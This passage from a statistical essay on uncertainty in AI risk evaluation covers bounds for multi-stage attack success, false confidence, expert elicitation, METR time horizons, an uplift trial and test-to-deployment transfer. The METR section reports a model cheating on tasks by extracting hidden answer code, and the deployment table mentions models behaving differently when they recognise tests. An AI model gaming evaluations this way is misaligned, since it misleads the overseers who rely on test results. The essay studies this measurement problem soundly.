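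For a single change, the evaluator can keep the coverage by squaring the interval instead of the draws. If the measured change is zero, the 95% interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and the squares of the values inside it run from 0 to 3.84. Whenever the first interval contains the true change, the second contains its square. The same reasoning works for any combination of parameters. The evaluator finds a region that has a 95% probability of containing all the true values at once, then reports the range of results calculated from the points in that region.

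### A chain of three stages

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack that has three stages: breaking into a network, gaining control of an administrator's account and copying the data. The agent succeeds at the first stage in 5 of 50 attempts, at the second in 10 of 40 and at the third in 2 of 20. Multiplying the observed rates gives an estimate of 0.25% for the whole attack.

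To get a guaranteed upper bound, the evaluator divides the 5% error level equally among the stages and calculates a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for each.

| Stage | Successes | Observed rate | Upper bound with 1.67% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 5 of 50 | 10% | 22.9% |
| Gaining control | 10 of 40 | 25% | 42.5% |
| Copying data | 2 of 20 | 10% | 33.6% |
| Product | | 0.25% | 3.3% |

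The chance that at least one of the three bounds is too low is at most 5%. When all three hold, the success rate of the whole attack is at most their product, so the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 3.3%. Three ordinary 95% bounds would give a product of 2.2%, but the same argument would guarantee only 85% coverage.

A fiducial calculation gives a smaller upper limit than the guaranteed bound. Each count has two fiducial distributions, and the upper ones for the three stages are Beta(6, 45), Beta(11, 30) and Beta(3, 18). If the evaluator draws a rate from each and multiplies them, 95% of the products fall below about 1.1%. This limit is approximate and is not guaranteed to lie above the true rate in 95% of repetitions. It is smaller because a high draw at one stage usually comes with ordinary draws at the others, whereas the guaranteed bound allows for all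 three rates being at their limits together.

The guaranteed bound is probably too cautious here. Applying Neyman's construction directly to the product could give a tighter bound with the same guarantee, but the evaluator would have to search all combinations of the three rates. A simpler option is to collect more data at the stage with the weakest evidence. If the agent had succeeded in 20 of 200 attempts at copying data instead of 2 of 20, the estimate would be unchanged, but the guaranteed bound would fall to about 1.5%. An evaluator who prefers the fiducial limit could simulate tests at several combinations of true rates to check whether the limit has adequate coverage for a chain like this one.

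### What the product leaves out

Both limits assume that attempts within a stage are independent and equally likely to succeed. The fiducial calculation also assumes that the three tests are independent, because it draws the rates separately. The guaranteed bound holds even if the tests are dependent, since the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the three individual error chances.

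Multiplying the rates is valid even if the stages aren't independent, provided that the second rate is the chance of gaining control after a successful break-in and the third is the chance of copying the data after both. An evaluator who tests the stages separately on different networks may not be measuring these rates. Suppose a tenth of networks are badly defended and the agent succeeds at every stage against them. It also gains control on another 15% of networks when the evaluator provides the initial access, but fails in all other cases. The separate rates are then 10%, 25% and 10%, as in the test, but the agent completes the attack on 10% of networks, 40 times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the rates.

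If the evaluator knows nothing about how success at one stage relates to success at another, the attack can succeed as often as its least successful stage. The guaranteed upper bound is then 22.9% instead of 3.3%. Testing the agent on complete attacks would avoid the problem, though successes could be too rare to count. As a compromise, the evaluator can start each stage from the state in which the agent left the previous one, rather than from a clean state the evaluator prepared.

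The definition of a stage also has to specify how many tries the agent gets. If it can try to copy the data five times, with an independent 10% chance each time, it succeeds at that stage 41% of the time, and the estimate for the whole attack rises from 0.25% to 1.0%. The product of the stage probabilities is also too low if an attacker can get around a failed stage by another route.

### Why poor tracking made satellites look safe

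Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, describe a case in which combining parameters through a probability distribution hides a danger. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, an operator must decide whether to move one. Tracking data give an estimate of their relative position at the closest point, with an approximately normal error. The standard method treats the true relative position as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The collision probability is the share of that distribution in which the satellites are closer together than their combined radius.

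Suppose the estimated distance is five combined radii. If the standard error of the position in each direction is 3.5 radii, the collision probability is about 1.5%. With a standard error of 20 radii, the probability falls to 0.12%, and with 160 radii it falls to 0.002%. The satellites appear safer when the operator knows less about their positions, an effect aerospace researchers call probability dilution.

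The calculation spreads a total probability of one over an ever larger area, while the area that counts as a collision stays the same size. This would make sense if the satellites were moving at random. Balch and colleagues give the example of two satellites on a certain collision course, one of which has a faulty thruster that pushes it in a random direction. A stronger push really would make a collision less likely, but poorer tracking data do not change the satellites' paths.

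If the standard error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the calculated probability of a safe pass is at least 99.5% whatever the tracking data show, even when they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that errors this large are normal, because satellites are metres across and position errors are usually hundreds of metres.

Operators know that they can't take these probabilities literally, so some act on very small ones. A NASA team treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. When two satellites are heading for a direct collision, the calculated probability exceeds this threshold 91% of the time if the standard error is 10 radii, 65% of the time if it is 20, and never if it is above about 34. No single threshold works, because the meaning of a calculated probability depends on the quality of the data.

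A Bayesian could reply that most close passes don't end in a collision, so a 99.5% probability of safety may be about right on average. This is a fair defence if the prior describes real passes. It is less helpful to an operator who wants to know what share of real collisions the warning system would miss, which can be all of them.

Balch and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence region for each of two satellites' positions and moving a satellite whenever the regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. If the regions extend four standard errors, the chance that either region misses its satellite is at most 0.227%, even if the tracking errors are related, so the collision rate is also at most 0.227%. The same method gives the upper bound on the three-stage attack, and it has a similar drawback here. When tracking is poor, the regions are large and often overlap,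 so the operator has to collect better data or make manoeuvres that turn out to be unnecessary.

### The false confidence theorem

A method suffers from false confidence when it has a high chance of assigning high belief to a false statement. Balch and colleagues prove that this affects every method that expresses uncertainty about a continuous parameter as an ordinary probability distribution with a bounded density. For any true parameter value, any level of belief below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is a false statement to which the method assigns at least that much belief at least that often.

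The proof uses a range around the true value that is narrow enough to receive very little probability for almost any data. The statement that the parameter lies outside this range is false, but it receives nearly all the probability. For example, the fiducial distribution for the invented benchmark score, which has a standard error of 3.7 points, never puts more than 2.2% probability on a range 0.2 points wide. If the true accuracy is exactly 60%, the false statement "accuracy is not within 0.1 points of 60%" therefore receives at least 97.8% belief in every test.

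Few people would ask about that statement, and the theorem proves only that affected statements exist. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, concedes that some of them are trivial. He finds that the ones that matter usually involve a nonlinear function of several parameters, such as the distance between two satellites. Another of his examples is the ratio of a normal population's standard deviation to its mean. He simulated 1,000 data sets of 10 measurements with a true ratio of 10 and used a prior designed for this ratio. The posterior probability of the false statement that the ratio is at most 9 was often close to 100%.

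Martin is not concerned about false confidence when a genuine prior describes how the parameter varies. He worries about default priors and general-purpose software, because the software's author can't know which questions others will use its output to answer. This seems a good reason for evaluators to check the particular risk calculation they plan to use, but a weak reason to give up probability distributions altogether. Despite the theorem, a one-sided limit for a single continuous parameter can have exact coverage.

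In 2020 Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Tore Schweder replied in *Confidence in Confidence Distributions!* that constructing a confidence distribution for the distance itself removes the satellite problem. For each possible distance, the analyst calculates the probability that tracking would give an estimate at least as large as the observed one. The value for a distance of one combined radius is the confidence that the satellites will collide. With an estimated distance of five radii, this confidence is below 0.01% if the standard error is one radius but 97% if it is 20 radii, so poor tracking no longer makes the pass look safe. The 97% means that the data provide almost no evidence against a collision, not that one is likely.

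Balch and colleagues include confidence distributions among the methods that suffer from false confidence, and their argument still applies to the new curve. If the satellites will pass three radii apart, the curve gives high confidence to the false statement that the distance is not within a millimetre of three radii. But the operator doesn't need to ask about that statement, and the curve has the right error rates for whether the satellites will collide, so the reply succeeds in practice. An evaluator who can build a confidence distribution for the risk itself should do so, rather than derive one from the parameters' separate distributions. Building one directly is often difficult when the risk combines many parameters.

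### Inferential models

Another way to avoid false confidence is to stop requiring that the belief in a statement and the belief in its opposite add up to 100%. Martin and Liu (2013), in *Inferential models*, propose a method that does this without a prior. For a benchmark score of 60% with a standard error of 3.7 points, it works as follows:

1. **Association.** As in Hannig's method, the analyst starts from an equation that links the data, the parameter and random noise. Here, the score equals the true accuracy plus an unseen error.
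2. **Prediction.** The analyst draws an error from its known distribution and forms a range that contains every error closer to zero. A draw of −4 points, for example, gives a range from −4 to 4. The fiducial method would use the single value −4, which has no chance of matching the actual error exactly.
3. **Combination.** The analyst subtracts the errors in the range from the score, which gives accuracies from 56% to 64%, and repeats the process many times.

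The belief in a statement is the share of these accuracy ranges in which every value fits the statement. Its plausibility is the share in which at least one value does. For the statement that accuracy is below 65%, the belief is 82% and the plausibility is 100%. For the opposite statement, the belief is zero and the plausibility is 18%. The fiducial probabilities of the two statements are 91% and 9%. Martin and Liu's method assigns the remaining 18% to neither statement, because that share of the ranges, such as 54% to 66%, includes values on both sides of 65%.

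In return, the method is valid, which means that it gives a false statement a belief of 95% or more in at most 5% of tests, a belief of 90% or more in at most 10%, and so on for every other level. If a statement is false, the true accuracy is not among the values it allows. Any accuracy range that contains only those values therefore excludes the true accuracy, which happens only when the predicted range of errors misses the actual error. So the belief in a false statement can't exceed the chance of such a miss, and that chance reaches 95% only if the actual error is among the largest 5%, which happens in 5% of tests.

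This limit applies to every statement, including the earlier problematic one that accuracy is not within 0.1 points of 60%. After a score of 60%, the belief in that statement is zero instead of 97.8%. The accuracies with a plausibility above 5% run from 52.8% to 67.2%, the same range as the ordinary confidence interval.

The drawback is that the conclusions are weaker. *Demystifying Inferential Models* (Cui and Hannig, 2022) shows that, when every draw of the noise fits the data, the fiducial probability always lies between the belief and the plausibility. It also shows that, when the ranges are nested as in this example, any statement with nonzero belief has a plausibility of 100%, so at most one of the two numbers is informative. Cui and Hannig suggest the gap between them may be too large. The conclusions can weaken even more for counts. After 3 harmful answers in 50, Dempster and Shafer's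 theory gave a 75% probability that the rate was definitely below 10%, but Martin and Liu's default ranges give a belief of only 50%.

The analyst can reduce the loss by choosing ranges that suit the question. For the statement that accuracy is below 65%, ranges that allow for errors in only one direction raise the belief from 82% to 91%, which equals the fiducial probability. Cui and Hannig prove that some choice of ranges gives this equality for any single statement, but that the guarantee holds only if the analyst chooses the ranges before seeing the data. An analyst who picks the ranges that give the most belief after seeing the score just gets the fiducial probability again, with its false confidence.

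An ordinary confidence region can be used in the same way. Balch and colleagues assign a belief of 95% to every statement that holds throughout a 95% region and zero to all others, and they prove that this is valid. In the three-stage attack, the statement that the success rate is at most 3.3% receives a belief of 95%. The statement that it is at most 1% receives zero, because the region includes combinations of stage rates whose product exceeds 1%. A more refined inferential model could assign intermediate beliefs, but the simple version is enough for a regulator with a fixed threshold.

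### Expert judgement in place of counts

The methods described so far need test results for every parameter. Evaluators can test how often an AI agent breaks into a practice network, but not how many criminal groups will use it or how much damage each attack will do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues ask experts for these numbers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

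The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage of the attack, with the stages taken from a standard catalogue of attack tactics. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous one, so the product does not assume that the stages are independent. They do assume that every stage is necessary and either succeeds or fails completely.

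Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and all nine worked on the same scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each parameter, each expert considered an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task, then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model produced the estimates by role-playing five experts, and a human expert reviewed the estimates.

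Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each set of answers, using a beta distribution for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b, with most likely value m and mean (a + 4m + b)/6. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time preserves any tendency of that expert to give high or low answers throughout. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for the expected yearly loss in dollars.

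This could use the same arithmetic as the fiducial calculation for the three-stage attack. An expert who had never seen the agent might describe their opinion of the three stages as Beta(6, 45), Beta(11, 30) and Beta(3, 18), and would get the same 1.1%. But the spread of those distributions would reflect the expert's uncertainty, not how the counts vary from one test to another. Nobody could calculate how often such limits contain the true loss without knowing how accurate this expert's judgements usually are.

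The results give some reason for doubt. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated much larger increases in risk from AI than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average did not always report wider uncertainty. One gave an estimate of about a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering it.

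The width of the estimates can also change the central result. For state espionage, the AI systems of late 2025 reduced expected losses in the model. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's estimates that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other reason was that the language model often replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the average. A reader could therefore mistake a change in how the estimator expressed uncertainty for a real reduction in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

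Risk scientists argue for using such judgements anyway. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, distinguish random variation from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about how the world works. Following the risk researcher Terje Aven, they hold that probabilities based on frequencies cannot fully describe epistemic uncertainty. A confidence interval from 50 attempts does not account for doubt about whether the practice network resembles a real one, and nobody can repeat the coming year to see how many criminals adopt a new AI model.

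Wilson and colleagues recommend subjective probabilities, along with a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is. An assessor who knows little can give a range, such as 25% to 50%. Wilson and colleagues interpret this to mean that the assessor considers the event at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one. Like Martin and Liu's belief and plausibility, a range lets the assessor avoid claiming more precision than they have. But Martin and Liu derive their numbers from a sampling model that limits how often a false statement receives high belief, whereas the assessor's range has no such guarantee, however carefully they considered it.

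The risk scientists are right that a frequency cannot represent every kind of ignorance, and the number of attackers matters even if an estimate leaves it out. But we can judge how accurate an expert's range is likely to be only if someone has compared that expert's earlier ranges with what happened. Few such records are likely to exist for rare AI harms.

An evaluator can keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by applying the confidence bound only to the tested stages and showing the result for several values of the untested quantities. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs $1 million, and the stage tests represent real attacks. The estimated success rate of 0.25% implies an expected loss of $2.5 million a year, and the 3.3% bound implies at most $33 million. If some experts expect 10,000 attempts instead, the upper bound becomes $330 million. The factor of 13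 between the estimate and its bound comes from the small number of tests, so more testing would reduce it. The factor of ten between the two bounds comes from disagreement about how often attackers will try, which testing the agent would not resolve.

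## Estimating task time horizons and human uplift

Even for a single parameter, an interval covers only the errors the analyst allowed to vary. METR's time horizon estimates and the biology trial by Hong and colleagues both have published intervals, with enough detail to check which errors they cover.

### The curve behind a time horizon

METR's curve for success against task length is logistic. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task of length t, in human working time, is

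1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as an item response model, with the logarithm of human time as the item's difficulty.

The horizon at 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which was four to six times shorter than h for the models in the original paper. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of 214 minutes would then succeed on 84% of half-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of 30-hour tasks.

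METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon formally by treating tasks as draws from a distribution of possible tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which its average probability of success, over all tasks of that length in the distribution, falls to one half. The horizon is therefore a parameter of the task distribution, like generalized accuracy, and its interval has to account for the variation from drawing different tasks.

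### What the bootstrap repeats

METR's interval comes from a three-level bootstrap. The software draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval.

For GPT-5, this gives a horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480, according to METR (2026), which introduced version 1.1 of the task suite in January. The original suite gave 138 minutes (interval 68 to 281), close to the estimate of around 2 hours and 17 minutes in the first section. The new estimate is 55% higher than the original suite's but lies inside the old interval.

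Most of the re-estimated horizons lie inside their old intervals too, but this is a weak check because the bootstrap allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while 155 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 came from the original 170, some with revisions. METR also thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the parameter being estimated changed between versions, and neither version's bootstrap can account for that.

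The errors in different models' horizons are also correlated, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* therefore expresses more confidence in the growth trend than in any one model's horizon. To compare two models, an evaluator should use the same resampled tasks for both.

Every resample keeps the same human times, scoring rules, agent software and curve shape. The human times depend heavily on who is timed. When METR timed work on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, so a horizon of several contractor hours might correspond to less than one hour of a maintainer's work. A task's rated length also excludes failed human attempts, because it is the geometric mean of the successful times. On the longer tasks in the original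 suite, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

### Too few long tasks

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR measured human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

The longer suite soon became too easy for newer models as well. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called version 1.1 nearly saturated. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added this model to its public tracker on May 8, it also warned that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

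The interval is so wide because the suite has too few long tasks to distinguish between models with very different horizons. With the slope from the earlier example, a model with an 8.5-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with a 55-hour horizon would succeed on 63%. Telling them apart would take many independent tasks of about that length. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the estimate of a strong model's horizon depends on extending the curve past the data.

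The estimate is "at least" 16 hours because of the limit of the task suite. The lower confidence bound is 8.5 hours, not 16, and a policy that depends on the model exceeding a threshold should use that figure. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that METR's plot ends with Mythos. METR had published results for a later model in June, but without a horizon that it considered robust.

### Assumptions that the interval leaves out

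In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and examined modelling assumptions that could change the results. The table summarises METR's (2026) findings on these assumptions.

| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Does the interval allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Often a factor of two either way | Yes |
| Penalty on steep curves, since removed | Removal lowered them by up to 20% | No |
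| Shape of the success curve | Reasonable alternatives lower them by up to 35% | No |
| Errors in rated task lengths | Correction might lower them by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | No |

The mistake was a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve too flat. For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty made the estimated horizon too long.

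Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. METR changed every failure in Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the results strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve gives failure on a trivial task almost no probability, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter. The bootstrap does not reveal this problem, because it fits the same kind of curve to every resample.

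Errors in task length cause another upward bias for the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest task ratings are more likely than others to be overestimates. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to lengths without error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours and 40 minutes, though METR warns that the method is very uncertain.

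METR finds that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval. This supports the estimate's order of magnitude but doesn't establish that the interval has 95% coverage. If the procedure overestimates the horizon by half, both ends of the interval are too high, and a corrected interval would extend well below the published lower limit. Most of METR's corrections to recent 50% horizons are downward, so we shouldn't expect the errors to cancel.

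Nguyen and Fithian found larger discrepancies for older models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log task length with a flexible curve shared by 26 models. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new curve changed the estimates substantially, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The curve also predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures. METR had tried flexible curves too, but fitted a separate one to each model, which leaves much less data for each curve.

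The flat stretch also affects how to interpret a change in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that improving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI model than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. Even a valid interval for each horizon would not show this difference.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

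| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, but it was calculated from a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so there was almost nothing to determine where the curve should fall.

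The estimates of 71 and over 270 hours both lie outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. Resampling could not have revealed this, because each scoring rule defines a different parameter. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Counting it as failure measures how often the model solves tasks legitimately, given its tendency to cheat, which may understate what it could do if it didn't cheat. Discarding the cheating attempts would measure legitimate ability only if the model cheated at random, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

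METR's standard rule has the advantage of being chosen beforehand. But an evaluator who wants an upper bound on a dangerous capability can't rely on it, because it probably underestimates the capability. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This seems sensible, but it relies on outside knowledge much as a prior does, so it doesn't count in favour of any of the three intervals.

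### An audit of the evidence for forecasts

Forecasters often extend a series of time horizons to predict when AI models will reach some threshold. Costa audited whether the public record up to August 12, 2026 could support such forecasts. The sample contained 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 recorded events such as releases, results and corrections. Costa selected the systems for their relevance and did not try to list every release.

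The audit asked five questions:

- Does the forecast define its target and the population it concerns?
- Has anyone measured both the predictor and the outcome on enough of the same systems?
- Are results from different benchmark versions on a common scale?
- Does the record include the test protocol and computing resources?
- Does the stated uncertainty allow for results that share a source?

Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon, so a forecast of horizons from compute would rest on those seven. The gaps were not random, since nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate and none of the open-weight systems had a horizon. The lack of horizons for open-weight systems is partly due to Costa's use of version 1.1 of METR's suite. METR lists several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, among those it measured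 in 2025 with the original suite.

Costa also compared the two versions of METR's suite on seven models with horizons from both. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose by 1.206 for each unit increase in the old ones, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the original suite, it was about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1. Joining old and new results without adjustment would therefore distort the growth rate. Seven models are too few to measure the distortion well, and the calculation treats the old horizons as exact.

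METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days (interval 129 to 211) on the original suite and 131 days (interval 107 to 161) on version 1.1. A forecaster who reports only one of these intervals leaves out the uncertainty about which suite to use. Costa concludes that a predicted date depends on a particular version of the measurement and on the assumptions that connect it to other versions.

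### The uplift trial without a prior

Human uplift is much simpler to calculate. In the biology trial, the completion rate was 5.2% (4 of 77) for novices with language models and 6.6% (5 of 76) for those without, a difference of −1.4 percentage points.

Robert Newcombe's method gives an approximate interval for this difference from the two groups' Wilson intervals, which are 2.0% to 12.6% for the model group and 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group. Within these intervals, the model group's true rate could be up to 7.4 points higher than observed, and the internet group's up to 3.7 points lower. Errors in the two groups are independent, so the method takes the square root of the sum of these distances squared, which is 8.3 points. Adding this to the observed difference of −1.4 points gives an upper limit of 6.9 points, and the same calculation in the other direction gives a lower limit of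 −9.9 points.

An evaluator who wants guaranteed coverage under the binomial model can calculate a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson interval for each group and subtract opposite ends. Both intervals contain their true rates with probability at least 95%, by the argument used for the three-stage attack. The resulting interval for the difference runs from −14.8 to 12.2 points.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that access to models would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. A separate survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted a rise from 12.0% to 27.0%. Even the guaranteed interval excludes these gains of 21.6 and 15 percentage points. However, the corresponding risk ratios, 2.15 and 2.25, both fall within the published interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few completions in either group, the trial can rule out a large absolute gain but not a large proportional one.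 Which gain matters depends on the decision. The absolute gain determines how many more of these novices would succeed, whereas a proportional gain might carry over to people who already have a higher success rate.

The trial also has an unusually concrete reference population. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers. If access to models made no difference to anyone, the same nine people would have completed the sequence whichever group they were in. Repeating the random assignment would then put at least four of them in the model group 76% of the time. Hong and colleagues report this as a P value of 0.759, which requires no assumption about how the 153 people came to take part.

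The intervals for the difference require more assumptions, because they treat the participants as independent draws from a population of similar novices. The participants were volunteers from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They worked in an equipped laboratory on tasks that Hong and colleagues had partly simplified. The model group used the leading models of June to August 2025, without the safety classifiers that normally screen answers. The 25 people who left early or attended too few sessions were counted as failures, so the parameter includes the effect of giving up. Neither interval applies to a repetition with different models or tasks, which would belong to a different reference population.

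### A ratio of 1.42 on a hypothetical task

Hong and colleagues also estimate that access to models multiplies success on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is for a new participant attempting a new task of the same general kind. Its upper limit happens to match that of the confidence interval for the core sequence, but that interval is for completing all three of the particular tasks in the sequence.

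Applying the Bayesian model to a new task requires an estimate of how much the benefit varies between tasks. The trial had only five tasks, so this estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including its priors. METR's bootstrap can simulate a new draw of tasks by resampling 79 task families, but resampling five tasks would be close to useless. Hong and colleagues also chose the model after the trial, by comparing how well several candidates predicted held-out data, although the other candidates gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

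Most participants who made progress never finished the core sequence, but the pooled estimate counts their successes on single tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference of 13.6 points. Newcombe's method gives an interval from −1.8 to 28.1 points for this task alone. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This makes it less plausible that the models were of no use, although the steps are not independent evidence, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones.

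The two analyses are compatible. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 1.42 gives 9.3%, a gain of 2.8 points, well inside the prior-free interval of −9.9 to 6.9. The number of additional successes a ratio implies depends on the baseline. On cell culture, the same ratio would raise success from 55% to 79%.

A regulator could use the prior-free interval to reject the claim that mid-2025 models gave such novices a 15-point better chance of completing the core sequence. The interval would not justify claiming that the models gave no help, because it includes a doubling of the success rate. The Bayesian model gives a direct probability, 85.5%, that access improves performance on a typical task. That figure depends on the priors and on the assumption that five chosen tasks can represent the laboratory work a future novice might attempt.

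## Carrying a test result over to deployment

If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.10%. That bound is exact for the population the prompts came from. A release decision concerns the requests that users will send, and the harm rate in this target population can be very different. A larger test narrows the interval but does not make the tested population more similar to the target population.

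Kaur lists three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and good results must extend beyond the particular prompts in the test. A confidence level addresses only the first.

### How deployment can differ from the test

| Difference | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of prompts | Users ask many medical questions, but the test had few | How common each kind of prompt is |
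| Users who search for failures | Someone keeps trying until the model gives a harmful answer | Which prompts the model receives, given its earlier answers |
| Tools or model version | The developer adds web access after testing | The chance of harm from the same prompt |
| Weak elicitation | The evaluator allowed one attempt, and users can make twenty | How much of the model's capability the test revealed |
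| Recognized tests | The model refuses in a test but would comply in real use | The model's behaviour during the test |

A change in the mix of prompts is simple to correct for because the model stays the same. The other differences are harder. For example, after a change of version or tools, the old interval describes a system that is no longer in use.

### A correction for a changed mix of prompts

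Suppose that prompts fall into kinds, and that the model is as likely to answer a given kind harmfully in deployment as in testing. Let pₖ be the share of kind k in the tested population, qₖ its share in deployment and hₖ its harm rate. The tested rate is the sum of pₖhₖ over k, and the deployed rate is the sum of qₖhₖ. If no kind is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing, then qₖ ≤ w × pₖ. Replacing each qₖ with w × pₖ cannot decrease the second sum, so the deployed rate is at most w times the tested rate.

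Some requests may belong to no kind that the test could have included. If they make up a share e of use, their harm rate could be anything up to 100%, so they add at most e:

deployed rate ≤ w × tested rate + e.

If a test finds no harmful answers in 3,000 and w = 20, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.10% in the test to 2% in deployment. If the test also could not have included 1% of deployed use (e = 1%), the deployment bound rises to 3%. The 95% confidence level still holds if w and e are correct, because the deployed rate is then below its bound whenever the tested rate is below 0.10%.

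The worst case is possible. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the tested population and 2% of real requests, and the model always answers it harmfully. A random test of 3,000 prompts contains three of this kind on average, but 5% of such tests contain none. The evaluator could then see no harmful answers in the test, even though the model answers 2% of real requests harmfully.

A larger test reduces only the first part of the bound. With 3 million clean answers and w = 20, that part falls to 0.002%, but if e is 1%, the total stays just above 1%. Once e is the larger part, finding out what the test omits would help more than adding similar prompts.

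The evaluator cannot estimate w or e from the test data, because the model's answers contain no information about what users will ask. Logs from an earlier model can help, though a new model may attract new uses. The values also depend on how finely the evaluator divides prompts into kinds. If medical questions make up 2% of the test and 4% of use, w for that kind is 2. But the test might contain short exam questions, while users describe their own symptoms over many messages. If the evaluator treats these as one kind, they are assuming that both have the same harm rate. Splitting them avoids that assumption, but the long conversations may then be absent from the test and count towards e. If the evaluator treated every distinct wording as a separate kind, almost all real use would lie outside the test.

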